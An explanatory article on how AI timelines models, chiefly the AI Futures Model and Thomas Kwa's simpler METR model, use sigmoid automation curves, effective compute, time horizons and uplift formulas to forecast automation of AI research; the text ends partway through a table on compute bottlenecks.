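# Sigmoid automation curves and the time-horizon metric in models of AI capability growth

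## The forecasting models and their vocabulary

An AI timelines model is a set of equations that forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach a given ability. Several of these models focus on the ability to do AI research, because an AI that could replace the people who build AI would also change how fast AI improves. They estimate the level of capability at which AI does nearly all AI research and the year it will reach that level.

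A forecaster needs a curve that gives the share of research work AI can do at each level of capability. The curve is S-shaped both in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a large model released in December 2025, and in the much smaller model that Thomas Kwa presented two months later in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. The forecaster also needs a forecast of how capability grows and a measurement that fixes where on the curve AI stands now. The AI Futures Project first used the time horizon for this, METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete.

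### Capability, automation and uplift

Both models measure capability as effective compute (E), which is the compute used to train an AI multiplied by software efficiency (S). Software efficiency is the number of times more compute a reference year's methods would need to reach the same capability as today's methods. If a company trains with ten times the compute it had in the reference year, and its methods need a fifth as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown fiftyfold.

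Progress means growth in the logarithm of effective compute, so going from 1 to 13 is as much progress as going from 13 to 169. In Kwa's inputs, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, and software efficiency grows by a factor of 5 a year in January 2026. Multiplying the two gives 13, so a 13-fold increase is roughly one year's progress at those rates.

Effective compute is a shaky unit because its definition relies on "the same capability", which presupposes some way of measuring capability. The AI Futures Project conceded this in August 2026, and it has come to doubt that a single number for training compute determines what an AI can do. By default, its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The underlying model has changed little, because it treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so each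 tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

The automated share (f) is the fraction of tasks that AI can do, between 0 and 1. Kwa put it between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. Kwa's share covers AI research and development as a whole, while the share in the AI Futures Model covers coding. In the AI Futures Model, choosing research directions and experiments is a separate skill called research taste.

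Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of human coders or researchers. In Kwa's arithmetic, an automated share of one half gives an uplift of 2. This is parallel uplift, which measures AI's help as extra workers, while serial uplift measures it as faster work. Serial uplift can be much smaller, because a hundred times as many programmers do not finish a project a hundred times sooner. In the AI Futures Model, serial uplift is roughly the square root of parallel uplift, so AI equivalent to having a hundred times as many programmers makes coding about ten times as fast.

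An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 4 minutes, meaning that GPT-4 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a professional about 4 minutes. The time the AI itself takes is not counted.

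The first milestone the AI Futures Project forecasts is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The December 2025 version of the model has a more exact test. If the AI were put into a present-day company with 5% of the company's compute and no human coders, the work would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Because the comparison is with coders who have no AI, an AI could pass this test while the company still found some of its engineers useful.

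### The logistic function and the logit scale

The S-shape comes from the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The value is close to 0 when x is very negative, exactly one half at x = 0, and close to 1 when x is large. The function's inverse is the logit, ln(f/(1−f)). When f is the automated fraction, the logit is the logarithm of the ratio between the automated part and the part still done by people.

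| Automated share (f) | Ratio f/(1−f) | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

A logistic curve becomes a straight line on the logit scale, where equal amounts of progress produce equal steps, but those steps are very unequal in percentage points. Going from 50% to 73% takes one unit, while going from 95% to 99% takes 1.65. So if AI went from automating 50% of all tasks to 73% in one year and progress continued at the same pace, reaching 99% would take another 3.6 years (calculated from the table). Near the top, each further unit removes a little under two thirds of the remaining work. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% never reaches 100%, so Kwa forecasts the date of 99% automation. The AI Futures Project set its ceiling at 105% so that its curve does cross 100%.

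### Three S-curves with different axes

This literature uses logistic curves in three places, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a conclusion about one to another.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation curve | Log effective compute | Share of tasks that AI can do | How much of the work can AI do at this capability? |
| Success curve | Length of task in human time | One AI's success rate | How long a task can this AI manage? |
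| Sigmoid over time | Release date | Time horizon of each new AI | Is growth in the time horizon levelling off? |

The automation curve contains no dates, so predicting a year from it requires a separate forecast of when effective compute will reach each level.

Each AI has its own success curve, which slopes downwards because longer tasks are harder. In METR's original version, the success rate on a task of length t is σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in these fits. The well-known upward trend appears only when one plots each AI's horizon against its release date. β is also unrelated to the slope of the automation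 curve, so an AI whose success falls off sharply with task length might belong to a period of fast or slow automation.

METR had fitted an exponential to the growth in time horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) over time, using the horizons of 15 leading AIs from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten, is 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but with an inflection point far in the future.

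Ge and colleagues' sigmoid has a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but this is weak evidence for the sigmoid. They minimised the error in the horizon itself, so the few newest AIs with the longest horizons dominate the fit, whereas METR minimised the error in its logarithm, which gives every doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is. Later data do not favour the simple sigmoid, because the rise still looks exponential in Nguyen and Fithian's recomputed plot, whose last entry is Claude Mythos in May 2026. Ge and colleagues also have a more elaborate version, which multiplies one sigmoid for basic ability by another for reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the two cannot be distinguished using data that end in May.

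The share of tasks automated and the success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rising curve for either must eventually level off. A time horizon has no upper limit, so if it levels off, that is an empirical finding about AI. A flattening automation curve near 100% does not show that AI has stopped improving, because effective compute can keep rising as before while the share has little room left to increase.

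### The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model

Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo introduced the AI Futures Model in a post. It replaced the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. They started from METR's time-horizon trend and considered three possibilities that a plain extrapolation leaves out: compute and staff may not keep growing at the same rate, AI may already be speeding up its own development, and successive doublings of the time horizon may get easier. Older models, such as Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, also divided AI research into tasks that are automated one after another. Their estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI came from comparisons with the brain, whereas the AI Futures Project bases its estimate on benchmarks.

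The model uses one set of formulas for three stages. In the first, AI automates coding until it becomes an Automated Coder. In the second, it gains research taste until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the third, AI improves itself towards superintelligence. Kwa counts 33 parameters in the model. The AI Futures Project admits that only some of them are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, but argues that putting the guesses in equations at least lets people inspect them and change them on the website.

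AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adopted newer METR data and a faster trend for the model, and an August revision added new ways of locating the Automated Coder. METR then estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets that estimate as implying that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the most aggressive of the August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. This is a single estimate with a wide range around it, but such a miss is a reason to examine the model's structure as well as its inputs.

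Kwa wrote his model after summarising the AI Futures Model for the forum LessWrong and finding it very complex. His model has 8 parameters and took about 15 hours of work. He objected in particular to the doubling difficulty growth factor, which is the ratio of the progress needed for one doubling of the time horizon to the progress needed for the previous doubling. Changing this parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder by about two decades, and he thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value. He therefore left out the time horizon and used the growth of software efficiency as a direct input, although he was first author on the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon.

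Two of his assumptions are cautious on purpose. AI never quite automates all of the work, and doing the automated tasks faster cannot make up for slow progress on the rest. He also leaves out research taste as a separate skill, so his model covers the approach to automated research and not what follows it. He describes his parameter values as educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around. A reader can therefore check the small model far more easily than the large one, but it has no better data underneath. (One trap for anyone who looks up the original: the first edition of the note calls the automated share a sigmoid in log S. The edition that METR (2026) put out a day later corrects this to log effective compute, which is what the equation contained all along.)

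### The loop inside both models

A company uses compute and human labour for research that raises software efficiency, though each gain is harder to find than the last. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, and the automation curve converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI automates. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the ones it cannot do. If 100 researchers cover 100 equal tasks and AI takes over 50 of them, each remaining task has two people on it instead of one. Research output rises, which raises software efficiency further. In the AI Futures Model, better research taste also raises output. Both models treat compute as an external input, and neither includes AI revenue paying for more chips.

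Uplift and the pace of progress are different quantities because labour is only one of the inputs to progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff in METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The 12-fold estimate comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high. Even if both figures were exact, they would be compatible, since extra labour brings diminishing returns and experiments still need compute. For the same reason, Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in employee productivity.

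The time horizon is outside the loop. The AI Futures Model uses it to set the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, which positions the automation curve. The August revision can instead set that compute level from uplift or company revenue, and each author weights the three methods. Kwa positions his curve with a rough estimate of how much of the work AI could do in January 2026.

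## The automation curve: shape, midpoint, slope and ceiling

### Kwa's formula

Kwa's note for METR gives the automated share as

f = σ(v(ln E − ln E_hac))

where σ is the logistic function and E is effective compute. E_hac is the midpoint, the effective compute of an AI that can automate half of all AI research and development tasks. The slope v, which Kwa calls the automation velocity, sets how much automation a given amount of progress brings. When E equals E_hac, the expression inside σ is zero and the share is 50%. If effective compute then grows by a factor of e^(1/v), the expression rises to 1 and the share to 73%.

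The same equation without the logistic function is

f/(1−f) = (E/E_hac)^v

so the ratio of automated to unautomated work grows as a power of effective compute, and v is the power. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which means that v lies between 0.24 and 0.67. In the middle of his range, at 1/v = 2.85, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the ratio by 1.28. A doubling therefore takes the share from 50% to 56%, but near the top it takes the share only from 99% to 99.2%.

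Kwa explains v as the growth in software efficiency needed to go from 50% to 73% automation. This is right only if training compute stays constant. The formula uses the product of training compute and software efficiency, so if training compute also grows, software efficiency has to grow by less than a factor of e^(1/v).

Kwa guessed that the share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. If it was 37.5%, the middle of that range, the midpoint lay at 2.1 times the effective compute of January 2026 for 1/v = 1.5, 4.3 times for 2.85 and 8.5 times for 4.2 (calculated from the formula). For all three values, AI was close to the middle of the curve, and most of the remaining distance was in the upper half.

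The rise from the same 37.5% to 99% shows how long the upper half of the curve is. The logit of 37.5% is −0.51 and the logit of 99% is 4.60, a difference of 5.11 logits. Each logit requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), so the full rise requires a factor of e^(5.11/v). The table gives this factor for three slopes, along with the factors for the two ends of Kwa's range of starting shares (all calculated from the formula).

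| 1/v | Growth in E from 50% to 73% | From 25% to 99% | From 37.5% to 99% | From 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 5,100-fold | 2,100-fold | 990-fold |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | 11 million-fold | 2.1 million-fold | 490,000-fold |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | 24 billion-fold | 2.1 billion-fold | 240 million-fold |

The required growth depends far more on the slope than on the starting share. Moving from one end of Kwa's range for 1/v to the other multiplies the required growth by a million, because 1/v multiplies all five logits in the exponent. Starting at 25% instead of 50% multiplies it by 5 on the steepest curve and by 100 on the shallowest. At the rates of early 2026, the growth in the middle column would take from about three years to more than eight, without accounting for AI speeding up research or compute growth slowing down. Kwa samples 1/v from a triangular distribution, so his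 simulations rarely use values near the ends of the range, but he names the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of his two main uncertainties.

### A ceiling of 100% or 105%

The AI Futures Model multiplies a logistic curve by 1.05 to give it a ceiling of 105%. A share above 100% has no meaning, so the curve stops at 100%, which it reaches at a finite level of effective compute.

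With a ceiling of K, the share is K·σ(x), where x is the distance from the midpoint in logistic units (one unit is a factor of e^(1/v) in effective compute). The share reaches 100% when σ(x) = 1/K, so x = −ln(K − 1). For a ceiling of 105%, x is ln 20, or 3.0. As the ceiling approaches 100% from above, x grows without limit, which is why a curve with a ceiling of exactly 100%, like Kwa's, never reaches it.

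| Ceiling | Share at the midpoint | Logistic units from the midpoint to 100% | Growth in E over that distance, at 1/v = 2.85 | Hardest tasks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101% | 50.5% | 4.6 | 500,000-fold | 1.0% |
| 105% | 52.5% | 3.0 | 5,100-fold | 4.8% |
| 120% | 60% | 1.6 | 98-fold | 16.7% |

Each task has a threshold, which is the effective compute at which AI becomes able to do it. The automation curve shows the share of tasks whose thresholds AI has passed. On an ordinary logistic curve, some thresholds are extremely high. Multiplying the curve by 1.05 and capping it at 100% is mathematically the same as deleting the hardest 4.8% of those tasks and treating the rest as the whole job, so the ceiling is an assumption about how hard the hardest task is.

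The ceiling makes a large difference at the very top of the curve. With a ceiling of 105%, going from 99% to 100% automation takes 0.19 logistic units. On Kwa's curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 units and still leaves some tasks unautomated.

The AI Futures Project needs an automation curve that reaches 100% at a finite point, rather than only approaching it, because it forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, which must do all of a company's coding. In its model, coding tasks substitute for one another so poorly that total output is zero if some fraction of them is left undone, so a company without human coders gets nothing done until AI can do every task.

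Kwa calls the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary". His equations do not work at full automation as written, because they divide human labour by the unautomated share, which would then be zero.

A finite endpoint is easier to defend than the specific ceiling of 105%. Human coders already do every task on the list, so an AI that matched the best of them at everything would automate all of it, and there is no obvious reason such an AI should need infinite effective compute. But this is not a reason to choose 105% over 101% or 120%, and at a fixed slope, the effective compute needed for full automation differs by a factor of about 5,000 between ceilings of 101% and 120%.

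The ceiling matters less in the AI Futures Model than the table suggests, because the model's slope depends on two chosen points on the curve. One is today's position, taken from an estimate of how much AI already helps coders. The other is 100% automation at the effective compute of the Automated Coder, which is estimated separately. Changing the ceiling changes the curve between these points but not the points themselves. If today's share is 37.5%, then halfway to the Automated Coder, measured in log effective compute, AI automates 89% of coding with a ceiling of 101%, 81% with 105% and 72% with 120% (calculated from the two points). A lower ceiling therefore means more automation between the two points, which can make the Automated Coder arrive sooner by speeding up the research that leads to it.

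### What a logistic curve implies about the hardest tasks

Kwa gives two reasons for choosing a logistic curve. It is the simplest function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and its upper tail fits his intuition that, once AI does more than half of the research, each further unit of progress will automate a constant fraction of the work people still do.

Simplicity is a weak reason to choose the logistic curve, because the cumulative normal curve also maps every number to a value between 0 and 1 and has the same number of parameters. If a normal curve matches Kwa's logistic curve at 50% and 73%, it is still within half a percentage point of it where the logistic curve reaches 80%, and no existing measurement could distinguish the two there. Yet the normal curve reaches 99% after 3.8 logistic units, compared with 4.6 for the logistic curve. At 1/v = 2.85, effective compute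 has to grow 47,000-fold from the midpoint to reach 99% on the normal curve and 490,000-fold on the logistic curve, a tenfold difference (calculated from the two curves).

The argument from the tail has more content. From Kwa's formula, the share that AI cannot yet do is

1 − f = 1/(1 + (E/E_hac)^v)

and when E is far above the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, which leaves

1 − f ≈ (E/E_hac)^(−v)

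When little work is left to automate, the remaining share approximately follows a power law in effective compute. The approximation gives 11.1% when the true figure is 10%, and 1.01% when the true figure is 1%. Each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the remaining share by 10^(−v), which is 22% if 1/v is 1.5, 45% if 1/v is 2.85 and 58% if 1/v is 4.2.

Kwa's intuition is therefore accurate near the top of the curve but only roughly right near the middle. One logistic unit of progress removes 46% of the remaining work when starting from 50% automation, 56% when starting from 73%, and just under two thirds near the top.

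Under a power law, AI becomes able to do the same fraction of the remaining tasks with each tenfold increase in effective compute, however few remain. Whether research follows this pattern is an empirical question. The hardest tasks might instead bunch together because they all depend on some ability that more effective compute supplies only slowly, such as learning from experiments that take months.

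A numerical example illustrates the effect of such a group. Suppose nine tenths of research tasks follow a logistic curve with 1/v = 2.85, and the other tenth follow a curve with the same slope but a midpoint a million times higher. This combined curve and a single logistic curve both start at 37.5%. After effective compute has grown 45-fold, the single curve is at 70% and the combined curve is at 66%. Kwa's estimate for January 2026 spans 25 percentage points, so a four-point gap would be too small to detect. But the single curve reaches 99% after a 2.1 million-fold increase, and the combined curve only after a 1.7 billion-fold increase (calculated from the two curves). Even with years of good data on the easier tasks, researchers might not detect the difference until AI had automated most of the work.

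The logistic curve is also symmetric, so changing its slope to reflect a belief about the hardest tasks also changes its estimate for the easiest ones, even without evidence to support that change. Suppose a forecaster becomes convinced that the last tasks will be very hard and raises 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2, while keeping the share in January 2026 at 37.5%. The shallower curve reaches 99% much later, as intended, but it also reaches 5% much earlier. With 1/v = 1.5, AI could do 5% of research when effective compute was 38 times lower than in January 2026, compared with 27,000 times lower with 1/v = 4.2 (calculated from the formula).

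A forecaster might believe that automation started recently and will finish slowly. Kwa's curve cannot represent that combination because a single slope governs both halves. An asymmetric curve with separate slopes could, but it would need another parameter. Evidence about the lower half would then do little to constrain the upper half, so the forecast would be less certain but would more accurately reflect what is known about the tail.

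### Earlier curves

Earlier models of AI automation had no slow tail. The Full Takeoff Model, from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), covers cognitive work in the whole economy and weights each task by its economic value in 2020. An AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do so "readily", meaning that firms would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson distinguishes this ability from actual automation, which also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the job needs.

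His counterpart to the slope is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed for AI that can do 100% of tasks and the amount needed for 20%. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. A larger gap means a shallower curve. His best guess was 10,000, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. In his main scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 operations and all of them at 10^36, assuming 2020 algorithms. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

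The evidence behind the figure of 10,000 was thin, as Davidson acknowledged, and it pointed in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to go from 20% to 100%, which suggests a gap of nearly 100,000.
- AI looked set to solve some language benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do.
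- Human and animal brains suggested a gap of only about 100. By his own "heroic" extrapolation from data on brain size and IQ, a brain ten times larger would add some 120 IQ points, and an AI ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute.
- Partly automating a job is awkward, because someone has to rearrange the work around the AI. An AI good enough to be worth that trouble may not be far from one that can do the entire job, which argues for a smaller gap.
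- If the hardest tasks require training in which the AI works for months before it gets feedback, while the easier ones require only seconds, the gap would exceed 100,000.

The gap also determines the rest of the curve, because the model's code calculates the effective compute for 5%, 10% and 50% of tasks from the gap and the requirement for 100%. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do nothing of economic value below 10^30 operations, but it can do 10% of tasks at about 10^31.1 and 50% at about 10^33.7. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds an average of 12 percentage points between 10% and 20%, 18 between 20% and 50%, and 22 between 50% and 100% (calculated from values on the curve). The curve is steepest at the end, where a logistic curve would flatten.

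The curve shares one weakness with the logistic. Raising the requirement for 100% of tasks a thousandfold, while keeping the requirement for 20% fixed, widens the gap between them, and the code then spreads out the early tasks as well as the late ones. The effective compute required for 5% of tasks falls to about a twelfth of its previous value. Raising the estimate for the hardest tasks therefore lowers the estimate for the easiest ones, although the first change gives no reason for the second.

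Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built a simpler curve into its model of AI and the world economy, which it described in *GATE* (2025). The curve has three parts. Below a threshold, extra effective compute automates nothing new and the share stays at its initial value. Above the threshold, the share rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute. When effective compute reaches the requirement for full automation, the share is 100% and stays there. On the sloping part,

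f = f_init + (1 − f_init) × (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ T + Δ)/Δ

where f_init is the initial share, T is the effective compute that full automation requires and Δ is the FLOP gap, here expressed as a number of tenfold increases. Epoch AI took the idea of the gap from Davidson, but measures it from the threshold instead of from a fixed 20%. The slope is (1 − f_init)/Δ for each tenfold increase. With an initial share of 20% and a gap of 10,000, for instance, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points until no tasks are left.

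E in this formula includes a fixed bonus for letting an AI compute for longer on each problem. Epoch AI sets the initial share of tasks that AI performs so that the model reproduces the fraction of economic output the world now spends on computing. It chose the straight line because it is easy to work with, and notes that any other function could replace it. Its documentation adds that tasks needing more training compute are, by implication, more complex to learn, but the model doesn't specify which real tasks these are.

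Every curve in this section assumes a fixed list of tasks, but as the paper also notes, automation may create new ones. If people respond to AI by taking on work that nobody did before, the automated share could stall or even fall while AI keeps improving.

Epoch AI describes its approach as similar to that of the economists Korinek and Suh, who in 2024 modelled work as a collection of tasks of differing complexity. In their model, as in Epoch AI's and Davidson's, AI trained with more compute can do more complex tasks. The automation curve is then the cumulative distribution of task complexity, and the spread of that distribution determines the slope. If tasks differ little in complexity, AI automates nearly all of them within a short stretch of progress. If they differ widely, the curve is shallow, and a few extremely complex tasks give it a long tail.

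These older models do not necessarily predict late dates. According to the December 2025 post by Lifland and colleagues, the Full Takeoff Model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

The table compares the curves' shapes by showing how much effective compute must grow to cover the same stretch of each. The figures are calculated from Davidson's best guess, the GATE formula with an initial share of 20% and a gap of 10,000, and the middle of Kwa's range for the two logistic curves. Only the shapes are comparable, since Davidson and Epoch AI model the whole economy and Davidson thought AI research somewhat easier to automate. He suggested that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might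 already do 40% of those in research.

| Curve | Growth in E from 20% to 50% | Growth in E from 50% to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | 52-fold | 190-fold, to 100% |
| GATE formula | 32-fold | 320-fold, to 100% |
| Logistic with a 105% ceiling, 1/v = 2.85 | 47-fold | 6,700-fold, to 100% |
| Kwa's logistic, 1/v = 2.85 | 52-fold | 490,000-fold, to 99% |

The curves nearly agree between 20% and 50%, where Davidson's figure happens to be the same as Kwa's. In the upper half they differ by a factor of about 2,500, even though Kwa's range ends one percentage point lower. If Kwa's estimate for January 2026 is right, measurements up to then came from the part of the curve where the choice of function hardly matters. A good fit to those measurements cannot show that the logistic form is right for the rest of the curve.

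## How a larger automated share speeds up research

### Amdahl's law and weak substitution

In his note for METR, Kwa converts the automated share into uplift with Amdahl's law, a rule computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1/((1−f) + f/s)

times as fast. As s grows, the second term shrinks to nothing, which leaves

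uplift = 1/(1−f)

Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so much faster than people that those tasks never delay the rest. Uplift at 90% automation is then 10. If the steps of a job must be done in sequence and AI is only ten times as fast as a person, the first formula gives an uplift of 5.3 for the same share, so the assumption nearly doubles the estimate.

Amdahl's law also treats tasks as perfect complements, meaning that extra output on one task is useless unless every other task keeps pace. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution. It combines the labour on all coding tasks with a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

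G = (∫₀¹ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here Gᵢ is the labour on task i, and ρ sets how well tasks substitute for one another. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as ρ goes to minus infinity the function approaches Amdahl's law. The model's default is ρ = −2.

Suppose L people would spread evenly over all tasks without AI, which gives a total of L. Now AI takes over a share f and supplies practically unlimited labour there. Because ρ is negative, an enormous Gᵢ raised to the power ρ is close to zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the integral. The people move to the remaining tasks, where Gᵢ is L/(1−f), and the total becomes

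((1−f) × (L/(1−f))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = L × (1−f)^(1/ρ − 1)

With ρ = −2 the exponent is −1.5, so uplift is (1−f)^(−1.5).

| Automated share (f) | Uplift under Amdahl's law | Uplift with ρ = −2 and free AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 |

At 90% automation, the factor of 32 is the product of two effects. Moving all the human workers to the remaining tenth of the tasks gives a factor of 10, as under Amdahl's law, and the abundant automated work gives another factor of 3.2 by partly making up for the scarce human work. The right-hand column is an upper limit because, in the AI Futures Model, AI starts out only somewhat faster than human coders at a newly automated task and speeds up as effective compute grows, and the company can use only a fixed share of its compute to run AI coders.

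Researchers do more than code, so coding uplift has to be converted into research uplift. In a note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) tried a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. If researchers produce eight times as much code and coding takes up half their time, their research uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. Under Amdahl's law, making that half of the job eight times as fast gives an uplift of only 1.8 (calculated from the formula).

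### Exponential uplift and the logistic curve are one assumption

Kwa's automation curve makes the ratio f/(1−f) a power of effective compute. Under Amdahl's law that ratio is also uplift minus one:

uplift − 1 = 1/(1−f) − 1 = f/(1−f) = (E/E_hac)^v

Uplift minus one is AI's contribution measured in human workforces, so an uplift of 3 means that AI adds the equivalent of two more workforces. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, this contribution grows exponentially. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the contribution doubles every 5 months when 1/v is 1.5, every 9 months when it is 2.85, and every 14 months when it is 4.2 (calculated from the identity).

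If effective compute grows steadily, forecasting a logistic curve for the automated share therefore makes the same assumption as forecasting exponential growth in uplift minus one, so neither forecast independently supports the other. The identity also shows why uplift keeps growing as the S-curve flattens near the top. Raising the automated share from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but multiplies uplift by ten.

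The identity no longer holds exactly when the ceiling is above 100%. With a ceiling of 105%, and writing u for (E/E_hac)^v,

uplift − 1 = 1.05u/(1 − 0.05u)

This is nearly exponential when u is small, but it goes to infinity at u = 20, the point of full automation. By the time AI automates 95% of the tasks, uplift minus one is doubling twice as fast as it did at the start (calculated from the formula). AI Futures Project reports the same pattern in its full model and attributes it to the ceiling. The trend there is roughly exponential far from the Automated Coder, and the doubling time shrinks as the model approaches it. Weak substitution has a similar effect. With ρ = −2 and free AI labour, the doubling time eventually falls by a third even under a ceiling of 100%.

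### From extra workers to research output

Uplift in this sense is parallel, and the AI Futures Model converts it to serial uplift by taking roughly its square root (an exponent of 0.5). Kwa's exponent, which he estimates at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, measures something different, so its lower value does not by itself make his estimate more pessimistic.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a law of the same form as Kwa's. They split the labour exponent into a penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, which they call "stepping on toes", and the weight of labour relative to compute. With this split, Kwa's inputs give a mild parallel penalty of 0.8 to 1 and a labour weight of only 0.12 to 0.35. His exponent is small mainly because he thinks research depends more on compute than on labour. The AI Futures Model applies its 0.5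 before compute enters the calculation.

Both models include compute as the resource for running experiments. Kwa multiplies labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function. The AI Futures Model combines them with a second CES function (ρ of about −0.15), then multiplies the result by research taste. Research taste is the second way that better AI speeds up research in this model.

Kwa's last step is an equation that he takes from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth:

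S′ = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S′ is the rate at which software efficiency improves, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. The product of the first two factors is research output. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate of software efficiency, which is research output divided by S^β. The exponent β measures how much harder each further improvement is to find. If β were zero, constant research output would produce exponential growth in software efficiency.

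In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65. When the automated share rises from 37.5% to 90%, 1−f falls from 0.625 to 0.1 and uplift rises 6.25-fold. Research output scales with uplift to the power α, so it rises by 47%. A 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency divides the growth rate by 1,000^0.65, or 89. The divisor is 8 at the low end of Kwa's range for β and 1,000 at the high end, which helps explain why his forecast date is so sensitive to β.

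At 1/v = 2.85, the rise from 37.5% to 90% takes a 2,200-fold increase in effective compute, which is three years of growth at the rates of early 2026. The table compares the two effects over those three years by showing how the growth rate of software efficiency would change (calculated from Kwa's equation and the middle of his ranges).

| What changes | By how much | Effect on the growth rate of S |
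|---|---|---|
| Uplift from automation | 6.25-fold | × 1.47 |
| Human researchers, doubling every year | 8-fold | × 1.55 |
| Compute, growing 2.6-fold a year | 18-fold | × 7.2 |
| Software efficiency, growing 5-fold a year | 125-fold | ÷ 23 |

Multiplying the four effects gives 0.71, so annual growth in software efficiency would slow from fivefold to roughly threefold. If the automated share had stayed at 37.5%, the product would have been 0.48. Automation matters in this model, but most of the offset to diminishing returns comes from growing compute.

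### Compute as a bottleneck

Kwa's Cobb-Douglas form lets research output grow without limit if either labour or compute does. Lifland says the AI Futures Model doesn't use this form because it is implausible that unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress while labour stayed constant. Kwa finds this less implausible. He thinks developers with unlimited compute would reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and could then take months to find algorithms that people with today's compute would need billions of years to find. He also argues that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models, so the choice of function hardly affects his results. Lifland accepts this for Kwa's model but not for his own, where full automation of coding changes the ratio much more.

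Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a stronger version of the bottleneck argument from Epoch AI, which holds that if experiments and insight are complements, better software can drive an acceleration only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research. It cited a study of US manufacturing whose estimate for labour and capital corresponds to ρ = −0.4, and thought even that degree of complementarity was enough to make a software-driven acceleration fizzle out.

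The next table, calculated from the two functions, shows how much a given uplift adds to research output if compute stays fixed. It assumes labour has a weight of 23.5% in today's research, the middle of Kwa's range, and ignores the parallel penalty.

| Uplift | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
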